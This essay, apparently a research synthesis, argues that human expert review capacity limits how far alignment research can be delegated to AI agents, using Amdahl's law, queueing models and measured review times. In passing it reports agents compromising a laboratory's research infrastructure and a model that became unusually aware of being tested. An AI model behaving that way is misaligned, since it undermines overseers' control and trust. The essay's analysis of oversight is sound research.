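# Human review capacity as a limit on delegating alignment research to AI

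## Delegated alignment research and the role of human checking

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. A system can be aligned without being very capable or having good aims. In an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a news article on automated safety work, a system that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

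Day to day, alignment research looks like much of machine learning. Researchers write tests of whether a model lies, deliberately train small models to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, look inside networks for signs of deception, and try training methods that might remove a fault. This work produces results, each of which is a finding, method, proof or evaluation that others may rely on. In a review, a person or another system examines a result to decide whether others can rely on it.

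### From a research goal to working practice

Some AI developers now want AI systems to do much of alignment research, mostly to save time. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, running code and using tools) would propose experiments, run them and write them up, while people set the goals and judge the results. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries about a period when AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while the work of making them safe still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He expects people to run out of time unless that safety work turns out to be small.

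The best-known statement of the plan is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a July 2023 post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It announced a new team whose goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured and set a four-year deadline. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would first train the automated researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Existing training methods depend on people's ability to supervise a model, and Leike and Sutskever wrote in the post that they did not expect people to supervise much smarter systems reliably. Part of their proposed solution was scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could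 not judge well or fast enough unaided.

The team later collapsed, but Leike kept the goal when he went on to lead alignment science at Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that during 2025 Claude, Anthropic's model, took over almost all the writing of research code, most of the reading of transcripts, and standard jobs such as running evaluations, which it could mostly do alone. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a safety project in which agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

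OpenAI gives a similar account of its own practice. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and adds that such a system could also do alignment research. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI made these measurements itself, partly with an AI classifier, and describes them as preliminary.

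Supporters and critics of delegating alignment research to AI agree that this is the laboratories' plan. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) describes AI assistance to safety research as the laboratories' main alignment strategy and wants more benchmarks to support it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it barely deserves to be called a plan. In *The Curve Bends You* (2026), he objects that mistakes get amplified as each system works on the next, in a task that is among the hardest to get right.

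### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much work the human judge has to do depends on whether the task is crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. One crisp alignment task is reducing how often jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) succeed on a fixed public benchmark. A fuzzy task has no clear success criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer. One fuzzy alignment task is judging how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a large model that nobody misaligned on purpose.

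Fuzzy tasks have no score to look up, so somebody has to read the work. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* (2026) treats qualitative grading by people as one gold standard for such tasks, for example asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept an AI system's change.

Most research falls between the two poles. Carlsmith sorts it by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to make a number go up. In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can do little more than think hard about the question. He is fairly optimistic about delegating the parts that experiments or formal methods can check, and expects those parts to help with the rest.

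Crisp tasks tend to contain fuzzy ones, though, because somebody has to choose which metric to improve. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, therefore counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, even though in current practice it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems for their agents because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. The paper of the same title acknowledges that such benchmarks are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in deployment.

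Leike accepts that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite trying for much of the year. He doubts that this blocks the plan. He argues that researchers have found ways to score several areas of alignment work, and that in others they could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. That would make a lot of the work crisp, and people would mainly have to judge one fuzzy question, whether a high score means what they hope it means.

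### Why human judgement is the gate

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives the fullest account of why answering that question is hard to automate. It first contrasts alignment research with capabilities research, the work of making models more able. Capabilities researchers get quick feedback by training a model, running a benchmark, changing the training and repeating, and the benchmark measures roughly what they want.

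Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model, when it could do real damage, will take a harmful action its developers did not intend. They cannot safely test this by putting an advanced model in that position, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and measurements of the model's internals. Someone then has to judge what this evidence implies about how the deployed model will behave.

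The judgements contribute to a safety assessment, which combines many results into an overall judgement of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain of these assessments, in which people and the current generation of agents gather evidence about the next generation. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after that. An over-optimistic assessment therefore leads the developer both to release a misaligned system and to use it in the next assessment.

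Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next model is safe. The combined case is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they all fail. Reviewers who check each paper separately might not notice that the papers share an assumption.

Scientists in other fields can recover from bad judgement because they can try again. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, and they gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that iteration corrects errors that individual experts miss. Iteration works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In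 alignment it may come too late, because a developer can act on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone discovers the mistake.

This is easy to overstate for today's models. Leike argues that correction currently works, citing Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The audits showed large improvements between the Claude models of May and November 2025. Anthropic also found and removed a dataset that had made one model unusually aware of being tested. Bowkis and colleagues grant that researchers can test their methods on models weaker than people, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to see, but they worry that the conclusions may not carry over to stronger systems.

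Some problems are already discovered only after they cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and only then shut down the service it used for training and restored it under tighter restrictions. Such incidents can lead to corrections, but hardly anyone would want to depend on them as systems grow more capable.

### The argument in premises

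If human judgement is the gate, the amount of judgement available matters. Call the expert hours available for review in a given period the review capacity. The argument that it limits delegation runs as follows:

1. Experts must check a result carefully before anyone relies on it.
2. The hours that experts have for checking grow slowly.
3. The output of AI agents grows fast.

So either most of the output waits unused, or each result gets less scrutiny.

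This conclusion follows only if the time careful review takes stays roughly constant, or at least falls more slowly than output rises. If better tools cut a week's checking to an hour, slow growth in expert hours would matter much less. Most practical proposals for answering the argument target this unstated assumption.

The need for careful expert checking (premise 1) is the most open to dispute. Carlsmith points out that human evaluation need not hold up the research, since agents could carry on while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This speeds up work inside the laboratory but helps less when a developer wants to deploy a model on the strength of that work, because some of the supporting results may still be unchecked. It also lets agents build on findings that no person has examined. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a flawed metric,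 whose flaw spreads through all the later research that optimises against it. How widely the premise holds depends on how many flawed results a quick check would miss, and on whether some results need only a less thorough check or none.

Headcounts give a first indication of expert hours (premise 2). Transformer reports an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk in 2018 and six times as many by 2025. That is growth of roughly 29% a year, or a doubling about every 2.7 years. Headcount is a rough proxy for review capacity, since many of these researchers could not judge a given result, and those able to judge it have their own research to do. Measurements of how long careful checking takes and how many people are competent to do it would be better evidence.

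Output (premise 3) has changed on a different timescale. By OpenAI's count, its agents' total running time was below the total working time of its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of the staff, so the ratio had more than tripled in about two and a half months. Running time is an input, whereas the premise depends on how many usable results the agents produce. Much of that time may produce nothing worth reviewing, and most of it is not spent on alignment. But agent hours would have to be extraordinarily wasteful for such a wide gap between the two growth rates to close by itself.

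Unused output is not always a loss. Leike suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones several times. A laboratory that discards nine dull results to find one good one has wasted little besides computing power, provided the filter is sound. It is worse for a laboratory to review output less thoroughly, because errors then enter its safety assessments. Which of these organisations will do under pressure is an empirical question, and Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Even careful organisations are subject to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up part of a process cannot speed up the whole beyond a limit set by the remaining part.

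### Too much to check, or too hard to check

The numbered argument is about quantity. Another difficulty, often raised alongside it, is that some results may be beyond human judgement however long the reviewer takes. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list the two separately among five bottlenecks in human supervision, as "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification".

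We can tell which difficulty a result presents by asking whether more time would help the reviewer. Suppose agents deliver two hundred evaluations, each with code that a competent researcher could audit in a day. That is too much for a small team to check, but more staff, better tools or a slower pace would help. Now suppose the agents deliver a single argument that a new model is safe, and it uses concepts that no person has or relies on patterns the agents learned from more data than anyone could read. Another year of reading might not help at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for superintelligence might rely on such concepts or patterns.

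A less exotic version of the problem may matter sooner. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so a reviewer can follow every step, feel confident and still approve a flawed result. A second reviewer with the same bias would approve it too.

Whether time or competence limits checking also depends on who does it. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine AI assistance that would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. A string theorist may just need enough time to read it. If experts are scarce and the checking falls to whoever is free, a lack of time can therefore become a lack of competence. Volume has a similar effect. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers under pressure to get through large quantities of AI work become even less likely to catch its mistakes.

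Researchers disagree about whether delegation will be limited first by reviewers' time or by their ability to spot errors. Leike expects people to be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own field. If so, the main limit on the next stage of delegation is review time. Bowkis and colleagues think that training on human approval will leave behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and that extra review time helps less with those. The disagreement is sharpest over judging what a body of evidence implies, and much milder over checking code and experimental logs, which researchers in 2026 can still understand when they have time to read them.

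## How checking time limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl on machines with many processors. Part of any program has to run in sequence, and extra processors don't speed up that part. The same algebra applies to research in which agents speed up production while people still do the checking.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time that a tool can speed up, and s the factor by which the tool speeds it up. The other share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the accelerated share now takes p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

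S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If a tool can accelerate 90% of a job, the whole job can never be more than 10 times faster. Most of the gain comes early. Speeding up that 90% by a factor of 10 makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, a factor of 100 makes it 9.2 times faster, and a factor of 1,000 makes it 9.9 times faster.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a set of professional tasks done on a computer, illustrates how much review can reduce the speed-up. Experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and they needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts. Including the time to review each attempt, and to redo the task whenever the model's version was worse, reduced the advantage to 1.12 times. Using GPT-4o, which failed more often, was slower than having the experts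 do the work alone.

Most of that loss came from redoing failed work, but even a perfect model's work would have needed review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone caps GPT-5's speed-up at 3.6 times in this workflow. The comparison slightly understates the model's advantage, because nobody reviews the human's version. If someone spent the same 109 minutes reviewing that too, the cap would be about 4.5 times. These results come from 2025 models doing ordinary office work, so they are little guide to the size of the speed-up in alignment research, but the same calculation applies there.

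### Delay and throughput

Checking time sets a minimum on delay, the time between starting a piece of work and being able to rely on it. It also limits throughput, the number of results a team can rely on in a year, to at most the team's expert hours that year divided by the review time per result.

Measures that raise review throughput may not shorten the delay in checking each result, and vice versa. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but a result that takes one person a week to check still takes a week. Splitting the review among four people shortens the delay but uses at least as many expert hours. Repeating a two-week training run adds two weeks to the delay but takes little of anyone's time.

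A laboratory that needs one answer before a release date has a different problem from one with a thousand unread reports. The argument that review capacity limits delegation is mostly about the second problem, which is one of throughput. Amdahl's formula works for both, but for throughput one must count human hours instead of elapsed time.

### An invented team of 20 researchers

A hypothetical team of 20 researchers, each working 1,600 hours a year, has 32,000 hours in total. Each result takes 400 hours to produce and 40 to check, so the team completes about 73 results a year.

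If agents took over production entirely and used no human time, the team could spend its whole year checking and get through 800 results, 11 times as many. This is Amdahl's limit again, since p is 400/440 and 1/(1 − p) is 11. It is an upper limit because it leaves nobody any time to direct the agents or think about what to study next. If the team spent only half its year checking, it would get through 400 results.

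AI results may also be harder to check. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) is a mathematics paper whose counterexample came out of long conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro and other models. The human effort mostly moved from generating arguments to verifying them. Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution removed some false claims of correctness but did not catch every error.

Suppose that each AI result takes the hypothetical team 80 hours to check, and that half of them fail. The team reviews 400 results and accepts 200, which is 2.75 times its old output. Each accepted result requires 160 expert hours, because the team also checks one that it rejects.

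| The invented team (32,000 hours a year) | Expert hours per accepted result | Accepted results a year | Multiple of the starting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People produce and check | 440 | 73 | 1 |
| Agents produce, 40-hour checks, all pass | 40 | 800 | 11 |
| Agents produce, 80-hour checks, half pass | 160 | 200 | 2.75 |

The last row understates the gain from using agents, because it compares them with researchers whose results always pass. If half of the human results failed too, the team would have started from 36 a year and the gain would be 5.5 times.

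Suppose instead that the agents deliver 8,000 candidate results and the team insists on checking all of them. Each result gets 4 hours, a tenth of the time a careful review takes in the easier case. The team could report far more output, but its reliability would depend on the errors that a 4-hour check misses.

How much human checking limits the speed-up from automation depends on how long checking takes relative to production. If checking takes as long as production did, the ceiling is a twofold speed-up. If it takes a tenth as long, the ceiling is 11, which would transform most research fields, and if it takes a hundredth as long, the ceiling is 101. Amdahl's law alone therefore doesn't show that automation has little to offer, as some people conclude from it. Anyone who expects little speed-up has to claim that careful checking takes a large fraction of the time production used to take,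 or that AI work takes unusually long to check. Either claim needs to be supported by measurements of hours worked.

The ratio also varies between results, and not in proportion to their length. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. An average ratio can therefore mislead a team that is switching to a different kind of work.

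### Queues near full load

The ceiling of 800 assumes that reviewers are never idle. A team can get close to it only by keeping a queue of work for them to review, and that queue quickly gets long.

Results arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to check than others. When reviewers have spare capacity, they clear the backlog from a busy week during the next quiet one. Near full load, quiet weeks are rare, so the backlog is still there when the next busy week begins. A reviewer who is idle in March also can't use those hours to check results that arrive in June.

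In the simplest textbook case, there is one reviewer, results arrive at random and review times vary at random. The average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is r/(1 − u), where r is the average review time and u is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 40 hours, this total is 80 working hours when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 400 at 90% and 4,000 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% increases the number of results checked by a tenth, but makes the average time from arrival to the end of review ten times as long.

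Twenty reviewers sharing one queue do much better, since whoever is free takes the next result. On the same assumptions, at 90% load a result waits about 11 hours for its review to start, and at 99% about 190 hours. But this requires every reviewer to be able to check every result. If only two members of the invented team can judge work on network internals, those results have to wait for one of them, even when the other eighteen are free.

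When candidates arrive faster than the team can check them, the average wait keeps growing. If 8,000 candidates arrive each year and the team can carefully check 800, the backlog grows by 7,200 a year, which would take the team nine years to check. The team then has to throw results away or shorten the reviews.

### Whether better AI needs less checking

All of this holds review time fixed. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, though, a sensible reviewer should spend less time looking for them, and Lijo works out how much less. In this account, checking is a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The reviewer keeps looking until another minute costs more than it is expected to save. The best checking time is then

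V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts that contain an error, c is the number of minutes lost when an error gets through, and R is the time needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds. Checking is not worth the time when q is below the threshold q†.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same number of minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. How much that matters depends on the stakes. In Lijo's illustration, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes 600. A worker facing a 10% error rate should check for about 12 minutes, and one facing a 1% error rate for less than one minute, so the better AI removes nearly all of the review time.

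If the loss from an escaped error is a thousand times larger, at 10,000 hours, the same formula gives a checking time of 47 minutes at a 10% error rate and 35 minutes at 1%, so an AI that is ten times more reliable reduces checking time by only about a quarter. Even 10,000 hours seems low for a mistake that leads a developer to release a dangerous system.

High stakes also greatly increase the number of audits needed to show that checking can stop. A team has to show that the error rate is below q†, which in Lijo's account it can do only by auditing drafts and finding nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, this takes 352 clean audits in a row in Lijo's original example and about 360,000 in the high-stakes version.

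The exact figures depend on the search formula, and Lijo finds that the logarithmic rule fails under other assumptions about how fast people find errors. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error, which is doubtful for fuzzy judgements where experts share a bias. Still, where mistakes are very harmful, review time will probably fall much more slowly than error rates do.

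### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Easier production also increases the amount of work to check, since a team that can run experiments with almost no effort will run more of them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, March 2026) examines how human effort grows with the amount of work.

Liang divides a task into E small decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify what they want in the novel decisions. They also have to verify the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces an agent can handle. Writing c_v, c_c and c_d for the cost per decision of those last three jobs, total human effort is

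H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Doubling the work therefore doubles the human effort. Better agents shrink the sum in brackets, possibly by a lot, but the effort stays proportional to the work. The effort stops growing only if all four terms fall to zero. On this account, there is no middle stage in which human effort keeps growing but more slowly than the work.

Liang states five assumptions behind this: decisions are roughly independent; a fixed proportion are novel and the rest are routine; verifying output means inspecting it; people know what they want before the work starts; and agents do not learn during the task.

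The proportionality between effort and task size is almost a sixth assumption, and Liang acknowledges that it is built into the model. The simulations cannot test it, because each simulated decision takes the same effort on average. In them, effort grows with task size to a power between 0.999 and 1.004, but a power close to 1 was to be expected from that setup.

The paper also cites evidence from real work, such as a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being highly novel. But no one measured their novelty, and if the developers had been faster, the same framework could have explained that by low novelty. A real test of the framework would track the human hours spent on tasks of increasing size, then repeat the measurements with better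 agents.

If checking effort grows in proportion to the number of candidates, the invented team would need 320,000 hours, or 200 full-time researchers, to check 8,000 candidates carefully. This estimate assumes that the checks are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail, because alignment experiments often share code, datasets and metrics. If 30 of the 40 hours spent on each result go to checking a test harness that a hundred results share, checking the harness once and then spending 10 hours on each result takes 1,030 hours instead of 4,000. The drawback is that if the reviewer misses an error in the harness, all hundred results are wrong.

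Hiring more people helps less than it might seem, because they have to coordinate. In one of Liang's worked examples, making agents ten times more productive shrinks the best team size from 100 people to 18, because each person has more output to fit together with everyone else's. The shortest possible completion time falls by less than half. Liang chose the coordination overhead for illustration, so the example is a reason to doubt that capacity scales with headcount, but it can't be used to estimate the shortfall.

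### Whether other work can replace checking

Amdahl's law offers no way for extra machine work to make up for missing human work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more general formula for AI research as a whole. If AI labour is unlimited, the most research that L human researchers can support is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well more of one task compensates for less of another. As σ approaches zero, tasks cannot replace each other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit.

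The ceiling depends heavily on σ. In the invented team, where ten-elevenths of the tasks are automated, the ceiling is 11 times the human-only output if σ is zero and about 470 times if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research.

Tadepalli's value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes research tasks in general and should not be used for review. The value for review depends on how strictly results must be checked. If an unchecked result counts for nothing, σ between production and review is zero, and no amount of agent work can make up for a shortage of review. In practice σ is probably above zero, because several independent replications by agents could replace some of the hours an expert would spend looking for bugs. Replications would not show whether the metric measures the right thing, however, because they would all use the same metric.

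### Whether review is the slowest step

Review limits a team's output only if nothing else limits it first. If the hypothetical team's computing budget covered only 300 experiments a year, careful checking would use 12,000 of the team's 32,000 hours, and the reviewers would be waiting for the agents.

Compute may well limit the speed-up too, particularly for work that requires training large models. Tadepalli's formula leaves out the compute that experiments use, so its high ceilings on the speed-up do not show that compute is plentiful. But compute is easier to redirect than expertise. A laboratory can move compute from another project to safety work this week, whereas a new reviewer may need years of training.

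Choosing what to study may also limit the speed-up. Africa's strategy note *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026) sorts alignment work into four kinds. He argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of well-specified experiments and is moving toward doing the same with open-ended technical work. The other two kinds, turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which research directions matter, are much harder to automate. An example of turning a worry into a question is defining deceptive alignment precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and trust that the test measures the right thing.

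Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this formalisation, and for three of the five the team says explicitly that it has not found the right crisp questions. He expects AI, used as a brainstorming partner, to roughly double the pace of this work, with no larger jump within 18 months. The evidence for this is informal, mostly conversations and staff impressions, and he calls the quantitative evidence thin.

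His bottleneck overlaps with review. An AI system can propose twenty ways of making a concern precise, but an expert then has to judge which of them captures it. This is also checking, though it happens earlier and what is being checked is less well defined, and it takes time from the same people. If framing each question took the hypothetical team 40 expert hours on top of the 40 for checking the answer, the ceiling would drop from 11 times the starting output to 6 times.

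*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main obstacle. It disputes the assumption that alignment research is limited by AI capability and will therefore speed up as models become more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from that assumption that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

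Review capacity could reasonably count as part of this, since a laboratory has to recruit reviewers, train them and give them the authority to reject work. But what a laboratory should spend on depends on which constraint it faces. It should free up its experts if review hours are the constraint, but if the constraint is its procedures, it may still not act on their reviews.

None of these sources measures all the candidate bottlenecks in the same laboratory, so any ranking is a guess. Review is probably the main constraint for well-specified experiments that need little compute. Africa's case is stronger for the least understood problems, because agents cannot overload reviewers with answers until someone has worked out what question to ask.

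### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, prompted a public argument over what Amdahl's law rules out. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each step towards superintelligence would take human researchers, and then how much AI would speed it up. The step from a superhuman AI researcher to a "superintelligent" one would take people 19 years, or about nine months with research running 25 times faster. The multipliers for the later milestones are 250 and 2,000.

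Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups of this size require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work. Developing a model involves many activities besides running experiments, such as collecting data and designing evaluations. He argued that if AI gives little help with activities that make up just 1% of the workload, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

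The forecast already contained a reply. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman answered that this argument holds when progress is the product of two factors, but that many activities in AI research cannot compensate for each other.

He changed his mind because of a comment Ryan Greenblatt left on the post. Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones already account for the weakest skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition at least competitive with the best people at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, as well as much faster and running in many copies. That leaves no slow human step to limit the overall speed-up under Amdahl's law. Greenblatt thought that a shortage of compute could still matter a great deal. One of AI 2027's authors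 agreed with him and wrote that "our analysis stands firm", while stressing how uncertain it was.

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. He was still unsure whether the largest speed-ups were possible with a fairly fixed supply of compute, data and human experts.

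Greenblatt's reply is right about AI 2027, but human review would still limit alignment research. Even if an AI could do every task, a rule that experts must check each result would require human work. The rule exists because nobody yet knows whether to trust the AI, and greater capability does not settle that question. A laboratory that reached the milestones would have to either keep the rule and accept the limit on its speed-up, or find grounds for relaxing the rule.

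To match a 25-fold acceleration, the invented team would have to cut its expert time per accepted result from 440 hours to under 18. A 250-fold acceleration would require less than two hours per result, and a 2,000-fold one about 13 minutes. Better experiments, discussed earlier, soften this limit because the ceiling applies to the number of results, and some results are worth far more than others. Eight hundred well-chosen results could advance the field by much more than 11 times as much as 73 ordinary ones did.

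It also matters whether the same limit slows the work of making models more capable. Carlsmith takes some comfort that evaluation is a bottleneck there and in most other science too, because a lot of money will therefore go into relieving it. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may arrive after most of the time for alignment research has gone. Capabilities researchers can also often use benchmarks to check their work. If that lets them work 25 times faster while the invented team works only 11 times faster, the team falls further behind each month, even though it is doing more alignment research than ever.

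## How long expert checking takes and who can do it

The invented team's 40 hours per check was an assumption. Real checks take from a few hours to more than a week, and much of the difference comes from what people mean by "checking".

A reviewer who only reads a paper judges whether it is clear, new and plausible, and trusts that the code does what the text describes. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the same numbers. Neither check shows whether the numbers support the claim. For example, a test of a model's honesty could give the same score on every run and still be measuring politeness. To find out what the test measures, someone has to think about what else could have produced the score, and perhaps run a new experiment.

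### Hours spent reading

Most figures on how long expert reading takes come from peer review at academic journals. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) gathers surveys in which reviewers reported how long a review took them. The average was 8.5 hours in a 2008 survey and 6 hours in a 2009 survey, and the median was 5 hours in 2016. These figures may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much they work. The reviewers' reports are short, averaging about 390 words in one large database.

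Aczel and colleagues estimate that the 4.7 million articles published in 2020 involved 21.8 million reviews, including reviews of manuscripts that journals rejected. At six hours per review, that is about 28 hours of reviewing per published article. Some of this effort is duplicated, since a manuscript that one journal rejects often goes to new reviewers at another.

Aczel and colleagues describe reviewing as a case of "cost disease", the economists' term for work that keeps getting relatively more expensive because it takes as much labour as it always did. The standard example is live classical music.

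These hours are too few to check every detail. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A few hours of reading therefore produces inconsistent verdicts, even on work by people.

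### Hours spent grading replications

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, provides a figure for a more thorough check. It asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into small pass-or-fail items, such as whether the code implements a certain method or whether the replication reproduces a reported difference.

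Experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt. The rubrics contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper, and the designers made each one small enough for an expert who knew the paper to check in under 15 minutes. At that rate, grading an attempt should take at most about 104 hours. An expert who took 40 hours would spend just under six minutes on each item on average.

Rerunning the code took very little of this time. Each submission had to include a script that regenerated all its results, and the team ran that script on a clean machine. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. Rerunning is this quick only when the experiments are small and whoever produced the result supplies such a script. Reviewers still have to rerun the code, because they can't fully establish that it is correct just by reading it.

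The tens of hours do not include writing the rubric, which took an expert several full days per paper. A reviewer of a new result has no rubric and must also decide whether to believe the conclusion. But that reviewer can skip details that would not change the conclusion, while the graders had to score them all.

Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, machine-learning doctorates to attempt some of the replications. On three papers, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours. Grading a replication can therefore take about as long as producing it, in which case Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to twofold, however quickly AI produces the replication. Original research takes much longer than replication, because nobody has already had the idea and shown that it works, so checking it should take a smaller share of the total time.

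### Sifting AI solutions to Erdős problems

Mathematics might seem easier to check, since a proof is either valid or not. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested this on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 their team, led from Google DeepMind, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that a public database still listed as open. They had too few experts to read 700 answers, so they checked them in stages:

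| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers left after a quick check by mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the area | 27 |
| Answers that specialists confirmed as correct and as addressing the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 200 answers that the team could grade definitively, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one.

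The specialists spent the most time checking whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. At one point the team believed that nine of the solutions were new. The number fell to five because of further searching by the team and outside experts, not because of problems with the mathematics. In another case, the agent correctly solved a problem that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's own wording was flawed. A formal proof, which a computer can check, would not have revealed either issue.

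People reviewed about 16 answers for each one that survived checking, while specialists reviewed only about two. The quick check by non-specialists saved a lot of scarce specialist time, although Feng and colleagues accepted that it might make the judgements noisier. They also think the right expert could easily have solved any of the 13 problems. The agent mostly saved the effort of finding out which of the 700 problems were easy.

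Some proofs are too difficult for reviewers to check fully. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on large computer calculations, and the journal's referees could not certify all of it. More hours of the same kind of refereeing would probably not have been enough to certify the rest. A formal proof appeared in 2017.

### Two AI papers and the experts who rejected them

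The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes closest to the case that matters for delegation, in which an expert gives an agent a research question and gets back a finished paper. They took the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so agents could not look up the answers. The papers' writers had already thought about the same questions for months and could judge the agents' work.

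One paper addressed whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted as directions in its weights, the numbers set during training. The other addressed how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model for tabular data less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access.

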